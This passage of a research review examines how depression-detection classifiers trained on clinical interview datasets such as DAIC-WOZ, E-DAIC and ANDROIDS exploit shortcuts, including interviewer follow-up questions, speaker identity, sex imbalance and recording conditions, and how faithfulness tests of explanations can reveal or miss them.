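Ã is the table of link strengths, scaled to adjust for differences in how many links each node has. W₀ holds 64 learned numbers for each node. Multiplying by Ã replaces a node's numbers with a blend of its neighbours' numbers, and the nonlinear function σ is applied to the result. The second step blends again, W₁ reduces the 64 numbers to two scores, and softmax converts these into probabilities of "depressed" and "control". Training compares only the interviews' probabilities with the labels, but the same calculation also gives both probabilities for each word.

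Burdisso and colleagues called a word a keyword if the model gave it a probability of depression above 0.5. A word can pass that threshold partly because of the words it usually occurs with, so its probability does not measure how much the word contributed to the prediction for a particular interview. The probability is a property of the trained model, and it makes it easy to list the words the model associates with depression.

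The researchers then mapped where the keywords fell in each interview. The participant-only network's keywords were scattered from beginning to end. In almost every depressed person's interview, the Ellie-only network's keywords formed narrow bands, mostly in one stretch after the halfway point when Ellie asks about past mental health problems.

A second experiment supports the map without relying on word probabilities. Burdisso and colleagues retrained the Longformer on either the first or the second half of Ellie's side of each interview. It scored 0.84 with the second half, the same as with all of Ellie's words, but only 0.60 with the first. They tuned both versions on the development set, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

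In interview 381, for example, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. A "yes" leads to further questions, including how long ago the diagnosis was, whether the participant still goes to therapy, and why they stopped. The Ellie-only graph network's classification of this person was based on four questions, and none of the rest of the conversation contributed, including the original question about a diagnosis. That question is of little use to the model because Ellie may ask it of people in either group. The follow-ups only make sense after a "yes", so they reveal the participant's answer even though the model never receives it.

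The follow-ups therefore reveal a person's history, whereas the label concerns the past two weeks. The participant in interview 381, for example, first saw a therapist at about the age of ten and stopped going as a teenager. Past depression makes present depression more likely, which would explain why the shortcut works in this dataset. But a model that relied on it would tend to flag people who have recovered and to miss the people screening is meant to find, those in a first episode, because they can truthfully say that nobody has diagnosed them.

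### Other datasets and unseen interviews

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more datasets and included interviews that had played no part in choosing the models. Their development scores again favoured the interviewer's side in most cases:

| Dataset | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
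| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The Longformer's lead on DAIC-WOZ was 0.12 in the first study but 0.02 here, although both used the same 35 people. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of training.

In E-DAIC and DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer-only graph network relied mainly on questions about how the person copes and whether they still go to therapy and find it useful. It gave little weight to other clinically relevant questions, such as those about symptoms or reasons for seeking help. E-DAIC includes interviews that Ellie conducted automatically, so the problem extends beyond a human operator's judgement. A fixed rule that triggers a request for more detail after a "yes" produces the same pattern.

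The most striking figure is 0.98 for ANDROIDS, whose interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The model's keywords in that dataset appeared in questions about family, work and the past week. The interviewers spoke to patients and controls in person, and may have phrased these questions differently for the two groups.

Another possible explanation is transcription error. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC supplies only the participant's side, so Watawana and colleagues treated all sound outside the participant's marked turns as the interviewer's and ran speech-recognition software on it. In one of their E-DAIC excerpts, the interviewer's side of a conversation about emotions includes "Thanks for watching!", which Ellie would not plausibly say there. Speech-recognition software sometimes produces such phrases from near-silence or background noise. If that happened often, the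 "interviewer's words" would also carry information about pauses or recording conditions. The researchers acknowledge that errors in transcription and speaker separation may have affected the comparison. The ANDROIDS result is therefore good evidence that something outside the patients' turns reveals the label, but weaker evidence that the questions themselves do.

Both graph networks scored much lower on the held-out DAIC-WOZ test interviews than on the development set. The interviewer-only version dropped from 0.88 to 0.62 and the participant-only version from 0.85 to 0.59, so the interviewer-only version kept its small lead. For the Longformer, the order reversed, with the participant-only version scoring 0.68 and the interviewer-only version 0.53. These scores imply that, among the 47 people tested, the participant-only Longformer correctly identified seven as depressed and the interviewer-only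 one only three.

Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that reads words in context may rely less on the shortcut. That fits the participant-only Longformer's better score, but it does not explain why the interviewer-only version, which could learn only from the prompts, lost so much accuracy. Overfitting to the development set could explain that loss. The two versions also differ by only four correct classifications out of 47, so chance may have contributed.

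On the E-DAIC test set, the interviewer-only Longformer again beat the participant-only model, 0.56 to 0.40. But labelling everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.41, so the participant-only model had learned almost nothing useful. The held-out results support a more modest claim than the development results do. Models can extract a real signal from the interviewer's words, but those words do not reliably predict depression better than the participant's.

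Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested how well language models can predict depression from Ellie's questions when they haven't been trained on any labels and so couldn't have learned the shortcut. Eleven general-purpose models filled in the PHQ-8 on behalf of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants. Given only Ellie's lines, the typical model reached an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The median AUC was 0.75 across configurations that read either the participant's words or the whole conversation.

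Any competent reader can thus learn a little about the person from the questions, but far more from the answers. F1 and AUC are different measures, and Lin used fairly small models, so the results aren't exactly comparable with those of the trained classifiers. But they suggest that much of the Ellie-only models' success came from training on this dataset's follow-up pattern. Avoiding this training still doesn't fully remove the interviewer's influence. When Lin's models each had to select the same number of people as depressed, giving them the full dialogue instead of only the participant's words changed the decision for 17% of participants.

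### The script inside the participant's answers

In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) deleted the interviewer's lines so that their models could not use them as a shortcut, and combined the participants' words with measures of the face and voice. They obtained a macro-F1 of about 0.53 on DAIC-WOZ, testing on people whose data had not been used for training or tuning. Their models and test procedure also differed from those of Burdisso and colleagues, so the low score does not measure how much the deletion reduced performance.

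Deleting Ellie's lines also leaves the effects of her questions in place. The participant in interview 381 still talks about being sent to a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist, and a reader could guess the question from the answer. When Burdisso and colleagues trained the participant-only Longformer on half-interviews, it scored 0.67 with the first half and 0.73 with the second, against 0.72 with the whole interview. The difference between the halves is much smaller than for Ellie's lines, but the second half, which contains the mental health questions, again did as well as the complete text.

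Automatic transcripts also leak the interviewer's words more directly, by attributing some of them to the participant. In one E-DAIC excerpt that Watawana and colleagues print, the question "why did you stop" appears as the participant's line, although it is plainly Ellie's follow-up about therapy. A participant-only model trained on such transcripts would still receive some of the interviewer's questions.

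Watawana and colleagues conclude that participant-only models reflect genuine linguistic cues, because the models' keywords are spread throughout the interview. The spread rules out dependence on a few fixed questions, but it doesn't show that the models have learned how depressed people speak, since a person can mention poor sleep, low mood and medication at any point. Testing that requires having the same person talk about different subjects.

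### The same person on and off the subject of symptoms

In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) used E-DAIC to compare each participant's symptom-dense passages with the same participant's symptom-light ones. Age, accent, personality and depression label are the same within each pair, so none of them can explain a difference in scores.

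A language model, gpt-oss-20b, sorted the passages. It rated each short piece of speech from 0 (no depression-related topic or cue) to 3 (strong, direct or repeated cues relevant to the speaker). It also recorded whether the piece was about the speaker or someone else, or denied a symptom. It could use neighbouring text only to work out details such as whom a pronoun referred to. Ishikawa and Duke set aside the passages in the middle category and kept participants who had at least ten seconds of speech of both kinds. They then calculated the difference in the classifier's probability of depression for each participant:

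Δ = p(symptom-dense) − p(symptom-light)

The text model gave people's symptom-dense passages a probability of depression that was, on average, 0.422 higher than the one it gave the same people's symptom-light passages. An increase from 0.30 to about 0.72, for example, would change the label at the usual cutoff of 0.5. For the audio model, the average difference was −0.004. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random starting points, the text difference was clearly positive every time, and the audio difference was never distinguishable from zero.

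The text result comes from 275 participants, but only 132 had usable pairs for both text and audio. Among those 132, the text difference exceeded the audio difference by 0.409 on average. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, Ishikawa and Duke randomly reversed the sign of each person's gap 5,000 times. The p-value was 0.0002, which is about the smallest possible with 5,000 repetitions.

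Those 275 participants make up all of E-DAIC, so everyone had at least ten seconds of symptom-dense speech, including the 189 people the study counts as not depressed. Their scores must also have risen on average, because even if the probability for all 86 depressed participants had jumped from 0 to 1, the others would have needed an average rise of about 0.16 to produce the overall figure. Some of them may have been describing mild symptoms or an earlier illness. For these people, a classifier's score depends partly on how long the interviewer keeps them talking about symptoms.

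The contrast with audio needs more caution because the annotator chose the passages by their words, which a text model receives and an audio model does not. This design favours a large effect for text. If researchers had instead sorted the passages by how monotone the voice was, the audio scores might have changed and the text scores stayed the same. An unchanged audio score also doesn't mean that the model responds to a stable vocal sign of depression. It could equally respond to the microphone or the speaker's identity, which are also the same in both passages. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) could classify E-DAIC recordings about as well from the first second or the silences as from the full audio.

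The size of the text effect also depends on the annotator. Ishikawa and Duke chose an automatic one so that nobody could adjust the passages after seeing the scores, and they accept that another rubric might give different numbers. Their rubric also rates depressive cues as well as topics. "I slept badly twice last week" and "I haven't slept properly in months and I can't see the point of anything" both describe symptoms, but the second is more likely to receive the top rating. Part of the 0.422 may therefore reflect how severe the reported symptoms were, which a good classifier ought to detect.

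### Whether talk of symptoms is a fair cue

There is a strong case for letting a classifier use what people say about their symptoms. Clinicians diagnose depression largely by asking about symptoms, as the PHQ-8 does. A person who describes weeks of hopelessness has given direct evidence of depression, and a classifier that ignored it in favour of pitch and pauses would be worse. Ishikawa and Duke also say such a signal is not necessarily invalid.

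Papers in this field often present their classifiers as detecting signs of depression in a person's language, which suggests that they measure something a questionnaire could not. If most of the signal is the participant's own report of symptoms, a high score shows only that the classifier has recovered what eight questions would have established in a few minutes. Such a classifier would also be of little help in conversations where nobody asks about symptoms.

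Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much a model's performance depends on the interview questions. They gave 110 people recruited at a university two interviews in one session. The first covered life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second consisted of ten questions about symptoms of depression. The interviewer rated the answers yes or no, and these ratings became the score to predict. GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model not trained on these data, then estimated from each transcript which symptoms the person had.

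The model's estimates correlated 0.90 with the interviewer's score when based on the symptom interview and 0.57 when based on the life-history interview. The symptom interview had an advantage because its transcript contains the replies that produced the score. When Li and colleagues compared the estimates with a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-9, that advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life-history interview. The interviewer's own score correlated only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so neither estimate had much room to do better.

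A near-perfect result is suspect because it can come from questions that repeat the label. Still, people revealed about as much of what the PHQ-9 measures when talking about their lives as when answering a list of symptom questions. The life-history interview did include questions about sleep, eating and mental health, but leaving sleep or appetite out of the score changed the correlations very little. The model searched both transcripts for reported symptoms, so the experiment provides no evidence that depressed people's phrasing is a cue.

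Removing the most explicit language is another way to estimate its importance. *DepressionAgent* describes a system in which a language model takes several roles, some looking for evidence of depression and others challenging it. The system correctly classified 92.4% of 885 D-Vlog videos. Deleting explicit depression-related words from the transcripts reduced this to 90.2%, and deleting every sentence that contained such a word reduced it to 86.9%. Most of this second loss came from missing more of the speakers labelled as depressed, as recall fell from 93.7% to 82.7%.

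The remaining 86.9% is surprisingly high, given that the D-Vlog labels depend on what speakers said about their symptoms. The system could still use the face and voice, but its accuracy was only 63.8% without a transcript, so most of the remaining evidence was probably verbal. A sentence such as "I can't get out of bed" reports a symptom but may survive the deletion because it names no illness. The test rules out a classifier that only searches for the word "depression", but it doesn't show how much of the remaining evidence is subtle.

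A useful explanation needs to distinguish a participant's report of a symptom from an interviewer's follow-up question. The report is evidence about the patient that a clinician can check by asking. A follow-up question reflects the interview's rules, so it would lose its predictive value if a clinic used a different script or asked everybody the same questions.

### When a faithful explanation points to a shortcut

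Suppose a clinic gives a classifier the full transcript of interview 381, and an attribution method highlights "diagnosed" and "therapy". The explanation could be faithful, because the Ellie-only models relied on words like these. It would also look plausible, because both words are obviously related to depression. But attribution scores don't show who said a word, so readers would need speaker labels to tell whether the classifier relied on the patient's words or Ellie's.

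*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in medical imaging. Heat maps for an X-ray classifier highlighted both cloudy areas of the lung and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the model used the markers. The heat maps were faithful to the model, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as diseased lung. Telling the two apart took knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

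Interpreting a model's evidence in depression interviews requires knowing who said each word, when, and what prompted it, so Watawana and colleagues recommend locating that evidence by speaker and time. Burdisso and colleagues had already done this for DAIC-WOZ. The shortcut became obvious only when they plotted the keywords over the course of each interview and read the questions asked where those keywords appeared. A ranked list of the same words would have looked like a reasonable description of depression.

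## Experiments on speaker identity, sex and recording conditions

Besides the interviewer's lines, the speaker's identity, their sex and the recording conditions can all act as shortcuts.

### How recognising a speaker produces a high score

*Speech-Based Depression Prediction Using Encoder-Weight-Only Transfer Learning and a Large Corpus* (2024) notes that public collections of depression-labelled speech contain only a few hundred speakers. Researchers therefore often cut each recording into short segments to get more training examples, and give each segment its speaker's label. Splitting these segments at random puts nearly every speaker in both the training and the test data, a problem called subject leakage. A model can then match a test segment to a voice from the training data and output that speaker's label. Such a model would score just as well if the labels were randomly reassigned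 among the speakers.

In *Manifestation of depression in speech*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) used speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers from networks trained to recognise people by voice. With 25 segments of five or six seconds from each DAIC-WOZ participant, a simple classifier told the 189 participants apart with an error rate of about 1%.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much test performance is affected by leakage, where the same speakers appear in the training and test data. They cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 speakers. Half of those speakers' segments (714) formed the test set for every model. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers. The second was the same size, but 714 of its segments (14%) were the test speakers' remaining segments.

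| Model | Accuracy, speakers not in training | Accuracy, speakers also in training |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.1% | 76.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned, all layers combined | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| XLS-R with acoustic measures, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 67.0% |

Both columns use the same test segments and the same amount of training data, so the difference between them comes from whether the test speakers also appear in the training data. Features from the first three models identified the right speaker among the 38 at least 91% of the time. Features from the last model did so only 5% of the time, close to the 2.6% expected by chance, and that model also gained least from the speaker overlap.

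The results in the first column are weaker than they look, because a model could score 54.76% by giving every segment the same answer. One model in the study scored exactly that under both conditions, and the fine-tuned wav2vec model is only four percentage points above it. The best model is 15 points above it, but with only 38 people the standard error is about eight points. The published macro-F1 scores are less reliable than the accuracies, since the single-answer model is listed at 0.71 when its true value would be 0.35.

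Each participant gave only one interview, so a voice from the training data had the same microphone, room and day in the test data. The experiment shows that models exploit something constant within an interview, but it can't show that this is the voice. Yeh and colleagues compare the overlapping condition to a clinic that already has a patient's earlier recordings. But the patient may have recovered since the last visit, and a model that recognised the voice would repeat the old label.

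### An audit of 25 speech studies

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) checked how common leakage is by examining the methods, and where possible the code, of 25 speech studies from an earlier systematic review. Twenty of the studies used DAIC-WOZ. Twelve of the 25 had leakage or a high risk of it. Only one averaged its results over several random seeds, which are numbers that determine a model's starting values and sometimes how the data are split.

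The evidence against the twelve varies. In seven, the audit found the same participants in training and test data, and in an eighth the evaluation data were part of the training data. A ninth cut its audio into 15-second segments and "likely" spread them across the sets. For two more, the only stated ground is that the training and validation error curves match suspiciously well. The audit appears to have flagged the last, *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (Ravi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by mistake. Its stated reason is that the paper "focuses on identifying speakers", but Ravi and colleagues trained on 107 people, tested on 35 others, and used speaker recognition only to remove identity from the features.

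To compare the studies, Sha and colleagues calculated Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives everyone the same answer, regardless of the groups' sizes. Kang and colleagues' classifier has a J of 0.35.

In the audit, the published J scores average 0.57 for the twelve studies flagged for leakage and 0.56 for the other thirteen, so leakage alone doesn't explain the high scores in this literature. Some of the thirteen may also have had leakage but described their splits too vaguely for anyone to notice. Choosing a model by its score on the evaluation data can also inflate results, even when no speaker appears in both the training and evaluation data.

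To isolate the mechanism, Sha and colleagues also used recordings of people reading the same short passage, cut each one in half, and averaged 60 cepstral coefficients over each half. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each second half by a majority vote of the five most similar first halves. These first halves came only from other people in one condition, but could include the tested speaker's own in the other.

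| Condition, average of 50 runs | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different speakers | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Speakers in both sets | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

A person's own first half can supply only one of the five votes. If it always does, and the other votes are independent, sensitivity should rise from 0.42 to about 0.62, close to the 0.60 observed. Specificity should have risen for the same reason, but it stayed at 0.68, and the paper does not explain why. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the leak, because it hardly changed. Without leakage, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 depending on the seed, a much larger difference than the leak produced.

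### A null result and how far it reaches

The recordings came from Bridge2AI, which covers 833 people from five specialist clinics in North America. Of these, 773 had scores on the nine-question PHQ, though the paper's two groups add up to 778. About 100 people scored 10 or more. Sha and colleagues chose eleven acoustic features that earlier work had found promising, including pitch variability, jitter and speaking rate. None had a correlation with depression above 0.08 in absolute value. Three standard classifiers using these features had average J values of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.02 on new speakers, and a recurrent network given the cepstral coefficients over time had a J of zero. One of the classifiers was right 78% of the time, but answering "not depressed" for everybody would have been right 87% of the time.

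The largest correlation, −0.08 for speaking rate, is in the direction clinicians would expect. Because only 13% of the sample counted as depressed, this correlation means that depressed people spoke more slowly by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in reading times in ANDROIDS was more than twice as large, and would produce a correlation of about 0.18 in a sample with the same proportion of depressed people. Bridge2AI is therefore evidence against a difference that large in its own population, but not against a small one.

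However, people in that population qualified because of known disorders, including vocal and neurological ones, so many of the "not depressed" speakers may have had jitter or slow speech for other reasons. They read a passage and retold a story, with no free conversation. Sha and colleagues had no access to the raw audio, so they couldn't use pretrained encoders such as WavLM, and they didn't tune their models. Their conclusion that they found no reliable evidence that audio can reveal mental disorders covers much more than they tested.

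However, simple vocal measures also perform poorly in interviews. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) averaged pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration over each DAIC-WOZ participant's words. The averages were consistent within an interview, with correlations of 0.84 or more between odd and even halves. Their correlations with PHQ-8 scores never exceeded 0.044, and the sample was large enough to exclude a true correlation of 0.20.

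Other studies that kept training and test speakers separate did find a signal. Dumpala and colleagues combined speaker embeddings with standard acoustic measures and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 66% on DAIC-WOZ interviews and 64% on Vocal Mind, a Canadian collection of recordings of 514 people speaking freely. These are J values of 0.32 and 0.28. Ravi and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.92 for 507 unseen women in CONVERGE, a collection of Mandarin interviews. They suspect that one of their encoders picked up room acoustics. Their features capture both the women's words and their tone.

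Acoustic evidence of depression looks weak in DAIC-WOZ. Li, Li and colleagues (*ParaCalib*, 2026) retrained five published acoustic models and tested them on the official test set, which shares no speakers with the training data. The models' AUCs were only slightly above chance, from 54% to 58%. The most reasonable reading is that speech contains some evidence of depression, that simple averages capture little of it, and that accuracies above 90% on this dataset need another explanation.

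### When the label follows the speaker's sex

Even when no speaker appears in both the training and test sets, a model can use traits that many speakers share. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of the 44 women are labelled depressed (39%) but only 14 of the 63 men (22%). A model that can infer the speaker's sex, mostly from pitch, therefore has some information about the label.

Bailey and Plumbley first drew attention to this imbalance in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020). They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a network that takes spectrograms as input, and retrained it on equal numbers of depressed women, depressed men, non-depressed women and non-depressed men. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Most of the loss was among depressed women, for whom F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.40, as one would expect if the network had been treating a female voice as a sign of depression.

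Less training data could also have contributed, since only 14 recordings remained in each of the four groups. But the original version also discarded material from people without depression to balance the classes, so the reduction was smaller than it appears. The scores of networks given the raw waveform changed less, ranging from a 5% loss to a 3% gain. Bailey and Plumbley suggest that raw audio may be more robust to this bias. However, a waveform contains pitch information just as a spectrogram does, and all the scores come from the same 35 people.

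Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, used a more revealing test set, in which depression was about equally common in women (7 of 24) and men (7 of 23). One model without bias mitigation still labelled women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, and another did so 1.9 times as often. Both models took the speaker's sex as an input, so these ratios don't measure what a model would pick up from the voice alone.

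Their remedy trains one branch on sex alone and another on sex and sound together. At prediction, it subtracts the output the model would give from the person's sex alone. In the first model this raised macro-F1 from 0.626 to 0.644, whereas balancing the training data lowered it to 0.593. The corrected model classified only one more person correctly out of 47. It also overshot, labelling women as depressed only 0.72 times as often as men. Balancing came closest to equal treatment, with a ratio of 0.96.

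A real cue can also work better for one sex. In ANDROIDS, where women outnumber men by more than two to one, *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) measured vocal tract movements and found a smaller difference between depressed and control speakers among the men. A model trained mainly on women may learn a cue that is weaker in men, and correcting for the base rates would not fix that.

### What the silences contain

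Jouaiti and Ma compared silences with full recordings from E-DAIC, with no speaker in both the training and test data, so subject leakage cannot explain their result. With wav2vec 2.0 features, the silences and the full audio both gave a weighted F1 of 0.74, a score that counts each class in proportion to its size. Always predicting "not depressed" would give about 0.66. The two other feature sets gave 0.67 and 0.66 on silences, so only the wav2vec 2.0 features captured anything useful there.

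The result for the first second of each recording is harder to accept. That second contains no speech in 84% of the files, yet its score matches the score for the entire interview to two decimal places in five of six comparisons. An error in preparing the files could produce this match. The silence result doesn't have this problem, but silences still contain breaths and sighs, which are behaviour rather than recording conditions. Removing background noise with software lowered the wav2vec score for silence to 0.69, which is consistent with noise being part of the signal.

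*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports 87.6% accuracy using only silent stretches from the Pitt corpus, an English dataset. That result is much stronger than the one for depression. Accuracy was about 50% for silences from a Mandarin dataset. Silence evidently reveals the diagnosis in some datasets but not others, so the check has to be repeated for each one.

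### Removing identity from the features

If identity is a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to train it out. Ravi and colleagues gave a depression network a second output that predicts who is speaking, and trained the network to do well on the first task and badly on the second:

L = L_depression − λ × L_speaker

Each L is an error that training would normally reduce. The minus sign makes training favor features from which the speaker is hard to identify, and λ sets how strongly. Macro-F1 on DAIC-WOZ rose from 0.619 to 0.646 with spectrograms, and by less with raw audio and wav2vec features. In most cases the features lost little information about the speaker's identity. For spectrograms, a measure of how well the features separate speakers fell only from 4.81 to 4.60.

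Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023), in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, applied a speaker-disentanglement penalty five times as heavy to the early layers as to the later ones. Macro-F1 rose from 0.633 to 0.735, while speaker identification accuracy fell from 42.3% to 4.7%. Both performance and privacy therefore seem to have improved.

Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The F1 scores imply that the network found 7 of 12 depressed people both before and after, while false alarms fell from seven to three. The gain is therefore four fewer false alarms, in the same 35-person development set that the researchers used to compare penalty settings. When the *ParaCalib* study retrained this model and evaluated it on the official test set, the model's macro-F1 was 0.514 and its AUC was 57.5%. To measure speaker identification, Wang and colleagues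 trained a classifier on features from the original network and then applied it to features from the new one. Retraining can change what each number in a feature list represents, so the old classifier might fail even if the new features still identified people well. A fair test would train a new speaker classifier on the new features.

Yeh and colleagues measured speaker identification within each trained model and found mixed results. Adversarial training reduced the fine-tuned wav2vec model's speaker identification from 91% to 67%, but the model still classified depression correctly in 94.8% of segments when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. For speakers not in the training data, adversarial training raised depression classification accuracy in three of six models and lowered it in the other three, by as much as nine percentage points.

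Removing speaker identity can reduce accuracy partly because some vocal features reflect both identity and mood. On DAIC-WOZ, Dumpala and colleagues found that speaker embeddings alone predicted depression better than standard acoustic measures (63% versus 56% balanced accuracy), even though no speaker was in both the training and test data. They also recorded 65 people repeatedly. The more a person's depression score differed between two recordings, the less similar the embeddings were. Longer gaps between recordings might explain some of that, since voices and phones also change over time. But if slow, flat speech helps identify a speaker, removing all identifying information will also remove some of the evidence for depression.

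*ParaCalib* limits the information it passes on by reducing each utterance to seven numbers, such as ratings of pitch variability and speaking rate. A test of whether two utterances came from the same speaker had an AUC of 52.9% with these numbers, compared with 78.7% with WavLM features. Depression classification on the DAIC-WOZ test set reached an AUC of 83.3%, or 77.9% when a language model first removed the content of what people said. Depression can therefore still be predicted without most of the information about speaker identity, although the higher AUC depends partly on what people said.

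### Why a heat map cannot separate mood from identity

Feng and Chaspari, in *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, built an interface that shows a spectrogram of the patient's speech and uses Grad-CAM to mark in white the parts that most influenced the model's prediction. Users were instructed in a tutorial to look in these parts for very dark or light areas and uneven energy as possible evidence of depression.

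If the white patch covers the lowest bands of a vowel, the same pixels carry several cues. The height of the bands depends on the speaker's pitch, which differs between women and men and from one person to another. Their movement over time reflects intonation, which may be flat. Their brightness depends on how loudly the person spoke and how far away the microphone was. Grad-CAM would mark the same patch whichever of these cues the model used. A bright patch over the eyes in a video is ambiguous in the same way.

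Attributing the prediction to a word doesn't help either. In their study of prosody, Yeh and colleagues tested whether people have a stable personal way of saying particular words. After they subtracted each speaker's overall level and each word's typical sound, almost nothing that remained recurred from one sentence to another. The speaker's overall level did recur, but it is partly a property of the equipment. They warn that a model that appears to have learned how someone says a word "may be learning which microphone this is".

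Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the data and checking whether the prediction or the score changes. Dividing the data by person prevents the model from recognising individual test speakers. A test set with equal rates of depression among women and men can show whether the model relies on sex, and a model trained only on silence shows how much the recording conditions reveal about the diagnosis. Jouaiti and Ma also altered the recordings in a dataset on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by nerve or brain damage. Shapley values ranked loudness as their classifier's most important cue, so they equalised the loudness of all the recordings and retrained it. The classifier still reached a weighted F1 of 0.83, but variation in the resonances of the voice now ranked highest. The first explanation may have described the original model correctly, even though the task did not require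 the loudness cue.

The most direct comparison follows one person through better and worse periods, because the speaker stays the same while the mood changes. Yeh and colleagues used 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 World Trade Center responders, with same-day ratings of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Within a person, pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration correlated at 0.04 or less with that day's symptoms. DAIC-WOZ does not allow this test for depression because it has only one interview and one label per person.

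## Tests of whether the explanations are correct and useful

Most tests of faithfulness change the input, the model or the training labels, then check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should. For example, if long pauses raised a person's score, removing them should lower it. These tests don't use anyone's opinion about which cues make sense, so researchers need experiments with people to learn whether an explanation helps a clinician.

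### Deleting and restoring the highest-ranked inputs

A deletion test removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. An insertion test starts with inputs missing and measures how much of the output returns when the highest-ranked ones go back in. Two related measures for text are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked inputs)

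sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top-ranked inputs)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked inputs takes away information the model relied on. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those inputs alone should produce nearly the same output.

Suppose the earlier classifier, whose score is the larger of pause length (2.0) and pitch flatness (1.9), also adds 0.5 for a lowered head, for a full score of 2.5. Pauses are the main cue in one explanation, and the lowered head is the main cue in another.

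| Cue named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only this cue | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lowered head | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Comprehensiveness tests whether an explanation identifies cues the model needed for its output, and sufficiency tests whether those cues alone could produce most of that output. The lowered head does better on comprehensiveness, because flat pitch makes up for the pauses when they are removed, but the pauses do better on sufficiency.

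Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of these measures and a third called infidelity. Infidelity tests the size of the attributions. It uses them to predict how far the score will fall when certain inputs are removed, then averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

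The original two-cue example, without the lowered head, shows how much depends on which inputs the researcher removes:

| Removed | Actual fall | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| Flat pitch | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Occlusion scores perfectly if the test removes one cue at a time, which is also how occlusion calculates its attributions. If the test removes both cues together, occlusion is the only one of the three methods that fails. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers must therefore justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation.

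### Inputs the model never saw

Deletion tests have the same weakness as occlusion. They create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change just because the input is strange. Deleting "slept" from "I haven't slept properly in months" leaves "I haven't properly in months", and cutting pauses out of a recording leaves joins that don't occur in natural speech. The altered input can even resemble a symptom of depression. If a researcher replaces video frames with copies of an earlier one, the face stops moving, as a depressed person's face might.

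As a safeguard, researchers can delete the same number of randomly chosen inputs and compare the results. They can also vary the method of deletion, as Liu and colleagues do by averaging their results over three methods: cutting the word out, replacing it with a blank symbol, and blocking the network's attention to it. Researchers can also retrain the model on the damaged inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on another cue, as Jouaiti and Ma's did after they equalised loudness. Retraining therefore tests whether the task requires the cue rather than whether the original model used it.

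Swapping inputs between people makes the test inputs less unnatural, because each part is still a real recording. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SIGMA* on a model that predicts PHQ-8 scores in E-DAIC from the participant's words, voice and face. Its mean absolute error on the 56 test participants was 3.30 points. Replacing the audio or video with another person's left almost all the predictions unchanged. This agrees with the results for each input alone, where the concordance coefficient was 0.746 for text, 0.002 for audio and 0.016 for video. A heat map of this model's facial input could therefore highlight a plausible cue, such as a missing smile, that had almost no effect on the prediction.

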